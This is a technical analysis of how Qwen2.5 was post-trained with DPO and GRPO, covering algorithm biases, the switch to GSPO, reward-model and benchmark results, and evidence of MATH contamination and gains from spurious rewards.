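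Each episode contained 2,048 samples, each a query–answer pair. With 8 answers per query, that makes 256 queries. The global batch size, the number of samples used for each update, was also 2,048, so each episode had one update, assuming the developers used each sample only once.

If so, the policy being updated is still identical to the one that wrote the answers, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of each token according to its answer's advantage, subject to the KL penalty. In practice, numerical differences between the generation and training software can move the ratios slightly away from 1.

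This is an inference from the batch figures. GRPO also permits several updates on the same samples, and the developers don't rule that out. The Qwen2.5-Math figures imply several updates per episode even if each sample is used only once.

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per query | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Samples per episode | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Queries per episode | 256 | 128 | 64 |
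| Batch size | 2,048 | 512 | 512 |
| Implied updates per episode | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Learning rate | Not given | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient β | Not given | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In Qwen2.5-Math, only the first update of each episode has ratios of 1. By the last update, the policy has changed several times since it generated the answers, so clipping can affect the update. Reusing answers this way is not necessarily harmful. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) tested a different way of training on slightly outdated samples, in which an older copy of the policy generates new answers for several updates. It performed as well as or significantly better than the fully up-to-date version.

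The Qwen2.5 Technical Report also omits the clipping range and the number of training steps. The clipping range hardly matters if there was one update per episode, but the other missing values do, because without clipping, the learning rate, the KL penalty and the length of training largely determine how far the policy moves.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that developers can drop the KL penalty when a rule-based checker gives the rewards, but that the penalty matters with a learned reward model. Since Qwen2.5's KL coefficient β and number of training steps are unknown, outsiders can't judge how much room the policy had to exploit its reward model.

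### Biases in the formula

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in GRPO. The first comes from dividing by the answer's length. An answer with an advantage of −1.73 is penalized 0.0173 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.00173 per token if it has 1,000, so bad answers tend to grow longer. Among good answers, shorter ones are reinforced more strongly per token. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently describes the same bias and finds that training on incorrect answers contributes significantly to it.

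The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to queries where the rewards barely differ. With pass/fail rewards, these are the queries that are very easy or very hard for the policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates that the division raises these queries' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems.

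Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model using a mathematics checker. Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing steadily longer and made incorrect answers much shorter, without hurting reasoning performance.

Both biases could affect Qwen2.5's online stage, though a reward model changes how they work. The length bias applies to any answer that scores below its group's average, even a good one. The conciseness criterion presumably offsets the length bias in part.

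The second bias may be worse with a reward model. Under pass/fail rewards, a group in which every answer passes or every answer fails produces no update. With 8 answers per query, that happens for 44% of the problems in the Llama estimate. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so a group of all-correct or all-wrong answers would still produce an update, driven by small differences in style or by noise. Qwen2.5's ordering puts such groups later in training, but dividing by the standard deviation then amplifies their small score differences.

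### Why Qwen moved to GSPO

In July 2025, the Qwen team replaced GRPO with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which it used to train its latest Qwen3 models. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) reports that GRPO training had become unstable for very large models and sometimes collapsed in a way the team could not reverse, even by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

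They blame the token-level probability ratios. When developers split a large set of answers across several updates, the ratios are meant to correct for changes in the policy since it generated the answers. But each ratio relies on a single sampled token, so it adds noise, which builds up over long answers.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer, which made the ratios fluctuate sharply. The team had previously worked around this by recording which experts the old policy used and forcing the new policy to use them too, which took extra memory and communication.

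GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

sᵢ = [π(yᵢ|x)/π_old(yᵢ|x)]^(1/|yᵢ|)

π_old is the copy of the policy that generated the answer. The exponent makes sᵢ the geometric mean of the token ratios, so one unusual token has little influence. Clipping applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. In a test with four updates per batch, GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, but it still learned more efficiently and did not need the mixture-of-experts workaround.

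The reason for the improvement is less certain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares GSPO with a version that doesn't use the ratio as a weight but still clips whole answers. The learning curves mostly overlap, so the clipping may account for most of the benefit. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that a single ratio hides differences between tokens and that GSPO's tight clipping can slow learning.

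GSPO doesn't address either of the biases that Liu and colleagues found. It still divides by the group's standard deviation, and its update still divides by the answer's length.

The switch to GSPO also doesn't imply that GRPO was a poor choice for Qwen2.5. When every ratio is 1, GRPO and GSPO make the same update under Zheng and colleagues' formulas. If Qwen2.5's online stage made only one update per episode, GSPO would have changed almost nothing, even for Turbo and Plus, the two mixture-of-experts models in the family.

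## What the report measured and what later tests add

In the main comparison of *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the 7B and 72B instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models beat their Qwen2 predecessors on all 13 public benchmarks. These four benchmarks are the most relevant to post-training.

| Test | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 48.1 | 81.2 | 25.0 | 52.0 |
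| MT-Bench | 9.12 | 9.35 | 8.26 | 8.75 |
| IFEval | 77.6 | 84.1 | 54.7 | 71.2 |
| MATH | 69.0 | 83.1 | 52.9 | 75.5 |

Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult queries from real users. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. MT-Bench uses 80 two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. Programs check the answers in the other two tests, IFEval and MATH. For IFEval, Qwen's developers count an answer as correct only if it obeys every checkable instruction in the query. MATH consists of competition problems with known final answers.

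The largest gain, 33 points, is on Arena-Hard. This test is also the closest to what the online stage trains for, because another model judges the overall quality of each answer. Language models used as judges tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, and the developers published neither answer lengths nor a score adjusted for length and style, so some of the gain could come from presentation.

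A comparison with Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-405B gives some reason to suspect that style raises Qwen2.5-72B's score on Arena-Hard. Qwen2.5-72B leads by 81.2 to 69.3 on that test but trails by 84.1 to 86.0 on IFEval, and by about two points on two tests of advanced knowledge. But it also leads by 9 points on MATH and 14 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and style doesn't affect the score on either.

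The MT-Bench gain at 72 billion parameters is only 0.23, and the test may be too noisy to measure that reliably. The Qwen2 report lists Qwen2-7B at 8.41, while the Qwen2.5 report lists the same model at 8.26.

The developers also ran in-house tests in English and Chinese. They write that Qwen2.5-72B matches or exceeds Llama-3.1-405B on everything except instruction following, where the English scores are 82.65 to 83.33. But in the English table, it is further behind on knowledge (66.09 to 67.10) and comprehension (74.43 to 75.55). In Chinese, it is ahead on instruction following but four points behind on coding.

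### Too many changes at once

These gains can't be credited to the two reinforcement learning stages, because the developers also increased the pre-training data from 7 to 18 trillion tokens and doubled the SFT data. The base models had improved at mathematics before post-training.

| MATH score | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B base model | 50.9 | 62.1 | 11.2 |
| 72B instruction-tuned | 69.0 | 83.1 | 14.1 |
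| 7B base model | 43.5 | 49.8 | 6.3 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 52.9 | 75.5 | 22.6 |

Subtracting the base model's gain from the instruction-tuned model's doesn't reliably show how much post-training added, because a base model's score is a poor guide to what pre-training contributes to the finished model. On HumanEval, another programming test, the 72B base model's score fell from 64.6 to 59.1 between generations, while the instruction-tuned model's rose from 86.0 to 86.6. Even if the subtraction were valid, it would leave about 3 points for the large model and 16 for the small one, and much of that could come from SFT, which now included step-by-step solutions from Qwen2.5-Math.

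Reward models also influenced the base models, because the developers used a general reward model and a mathematical one to filter synthetic text for pre-training. Pre-training and preference training are therefore not fully separate.

The developers published no comparison of one model's test results after SFT, DPO, and GRPO, so readers can't tell how much each stage contributed. They did have checkpoints from all three kinds of training, which they used to generate answers for the reward model.

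### The closest thing to a before-and-after test

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide a partial substitute in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, which describes versions of Qwen2.5 that can read up to a million tokens. After SFT, they trained these models with a method similar to DPO, reusing the pairs from Qwen2.5's offline stage. They tested the models before and after this training on LongBench-Chat, which measures the quality of answers about documents of up to 100,000 tokens.

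| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

All three improved, even though none of the training examples exceeded 8,192 tokens. This is the best direct evidence that the offline pairs helped, although the pairs taught different skills: mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic. The developers published no before-and-after scores on MATH or IFEval, where the pairs should have helped most.

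Comparing the standard and long-context models in the same report gives a rough check on the online stage. The standard models went through both stages, while the report describes only offline reinforcement learning for the long-context models.

| Test | Standard 7B | 7B-1M | Standard 14B | 14B-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 52.0 | 48.1 | 68.3 | 70.2 |
| MT-Bench | 8.75 | 8.30 | 8.88 | 8.89 |
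| IFEval | 71.2 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| MATH | 75.5 | 72.9 | 80.0 | 79.5 |

If the long-context models did skip GRPO, the 7B results suggest that GRPO improved general answer quality, but the 14B results show no benefit. The long-context models also had different pre-training and SFT, which could have hidden a benefit or made one appear where there was none. Still, if GRPO had a large and consistent effect, it would probably have appeared at both sizes.

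### How good was the reward model?

The developers compared their 72-billion-parameter reward model with Nexusflow's Athene and two of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Most scores are the percentage of cases in which the reward model preferred the right answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-RM-72B | Athene-RM-70B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Nemotron-4-340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.59 | 88.32 | 94.10 | 92.00 |
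| RMB | 68.71 | 73.98 | 64.57 | 59.83 |
| PPE, human preferences | 64.80 | 66.48 | 64.32 | 59.28 |
| PPE, objective average | 69.85 | 69.09 | 63.62 | 60.64 |
| Chinese human preferences | 61.27 | 61.11 | 59.95 | 50.46 |

The developers write that their model leads on PPE, but it leads only on the objective part, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers. Athene did better on PPE's human preferences. On the in-house Chinese test, Qwen leads by 0.16 points. Its score of 61.27% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing, although disagreement between people would keep even a perfect model well below 100%.

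The PPE results are also relevant to the developers' reason for keeping mathematics in the offline stage. Their finished reward model was better at recognising correct mathematics than at predicting human preferences, scoring 81.48% on the MATH part of PPE and 64.80% on human preferences. Its MATH score was also higher than those of the other three models. However, it had trained on the offline pairs and might have done much worse without them. Its score of 59.80% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fits the developers' concern better.

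The report gives two warnings about reward-model benchmarks. One is that tuning a reward model to a single benchmark can make it worse on others. The table is consistent with this, since Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B comes first on RewardBench and third on RMB, while Athene comes last on RewardBench and first on RMB. But the benchmarks may measure different things, and the table doesn't show whether anyone tuned a model to RewardBench.

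The more important warning is that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not reliably produce a better policy after reinforcement learning. The developers say they learned this through repeated experiments, but published no data. Razin and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy alone was a poor guide to the resulting policy, though they tested much smaller models. The respectable benchmark results of Qwen's reward model are therefore weak evidence that the online stage worked.

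### Harmlessness and bias

The Qwen2.5 report contains no safety or bias test of the finished models, although the labelling criteria included harmlessness and debiasing, and the developers describe online training as "maintaining safety".

The Qwen2 report did include a safety test. Yang and colleagues gave the models prompts in several languages that were likely to get around their safeguards and measured the percentage of harmful responses.

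| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

This was a limited test, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. But repeating it would at least have shown whether Qwen2.5 was more or less likely than Qwen2 to produce harmful answers.

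The reward model's benchmark results can't replace safety tests of the policy. It scored 92.71% on RewardBench's safety section but only 73.94% on RMB's harmlessness pairs, where it preferred the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that the reward model can recognise a harmless answer, and the policy might still not produce one.

There is even less evidence on bias. None of the tests measures whether the models treat groups differently, lean politically, or avoid politically sensitive questions. The closest is BLEnD, which tests everyday cultural knowledge, but a model can know a culture well and still be biased against its people. Qwen2.5-72B scored 32.48 on it, up from 25.90 for Qwen2-72B. The evidence on truthfulness and conciseness is almost as thin. The developers ran TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, only on the base models, and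 they report no measure of conciseness.

### Had Qwen2.5 seen the MATH problems?

MATH has been public since 2021, so its problems and solutions could easily have ended up in the pre-training data. Qwen's developers tried to prevent this by removing any training text that shared at least 13 tokens, in the same order, with a test problem, if those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. This filter would still miss a sufficiently reworded problem.

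For Qwen2, Yang and colleagues also checked whether any remaining overlap with the training data affected scores. They flagged every test problem that shared a run of 13 tokens with that data, which came to 31.7% of MATH. Qwen2-72B scored 74.6% on the other problems and 69.0% overall, which implies about 57% on the flagged ones. Memorisation would have made the score on the flagged problems higher, not lower, unless those problems were much harder. They concluded that most of the flags were false positives caused by common mathematical expressions. They published no such analysis for Qwen2.5.

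In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Exact completions (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
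| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on the newer LiveMathBench. This gap strongly suggests that the model had already seen many of the older problems.

This doesn't mean that memorisation explains most of Qwen2.5's MATH score. A model may be able to work out the answer to a problem it has memorised, and Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models performed well on the newer tests too. They tested 7B models, so the effect of memorisation on the 72B model's score of 83.1 is unknown. If Qwen2 had seen many of the same problems, the gain between generations would be less inflated than the scores.

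### Improvement from random rewards

Much of the dispute over contamination concerns *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
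| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards unrelated to correctness rarely helped the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested. They attribute part of the difference between these models and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the latter's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it couldn't run any. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training with coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the general Qwen2.5-7B model's accuracy from 41.6% to 22.2%, so the habit helps only some Qwen models.

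Rewards assigned by coin flip can affect training because of clipping. With a clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many updates, this can strengthen the model's existing tendencies. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, or made only one update per batch of answers, the gains depended on chance. If Qwen2.5's online stage also made one update per episode, as its batch sizes suggest, this effect can't explain its results.

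Wu and colleagues accept the role of clipping but argue that it mainly brings out memorised answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 can't have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. This is good evidence that random rewards don't improve general mathematical ability, but weaker evidence for memorisation, because the model's coding habit may also help less with long arithmetic expressions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours the memorisation account.

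Part of the gain may not come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the chat template, the standard formatting around a query. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought the model back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples.

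*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), by Chen, Li and colleagues, one of whom works at Alibaba, disputes the memorisation account. It reports gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, and concludes that contamination alone can't explain the effect. It also argues that clipping makes a model's answers less varied but doesn't itself teach the model anything useful. However, it cites other researchers' experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

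Even if Chen and colleagues are right about random rewards, Qwen2.5 could still have seen the MATH problems. Their argument doesn't address the evidence for that, which comes from the truncated problems.

In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability, and they recommend testing methods on several model families. This is a reason to be cautious about the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 base models to compare checkers and versions of GRPO. The warning applies less to Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison of offline and online training, because they used a Llama model.
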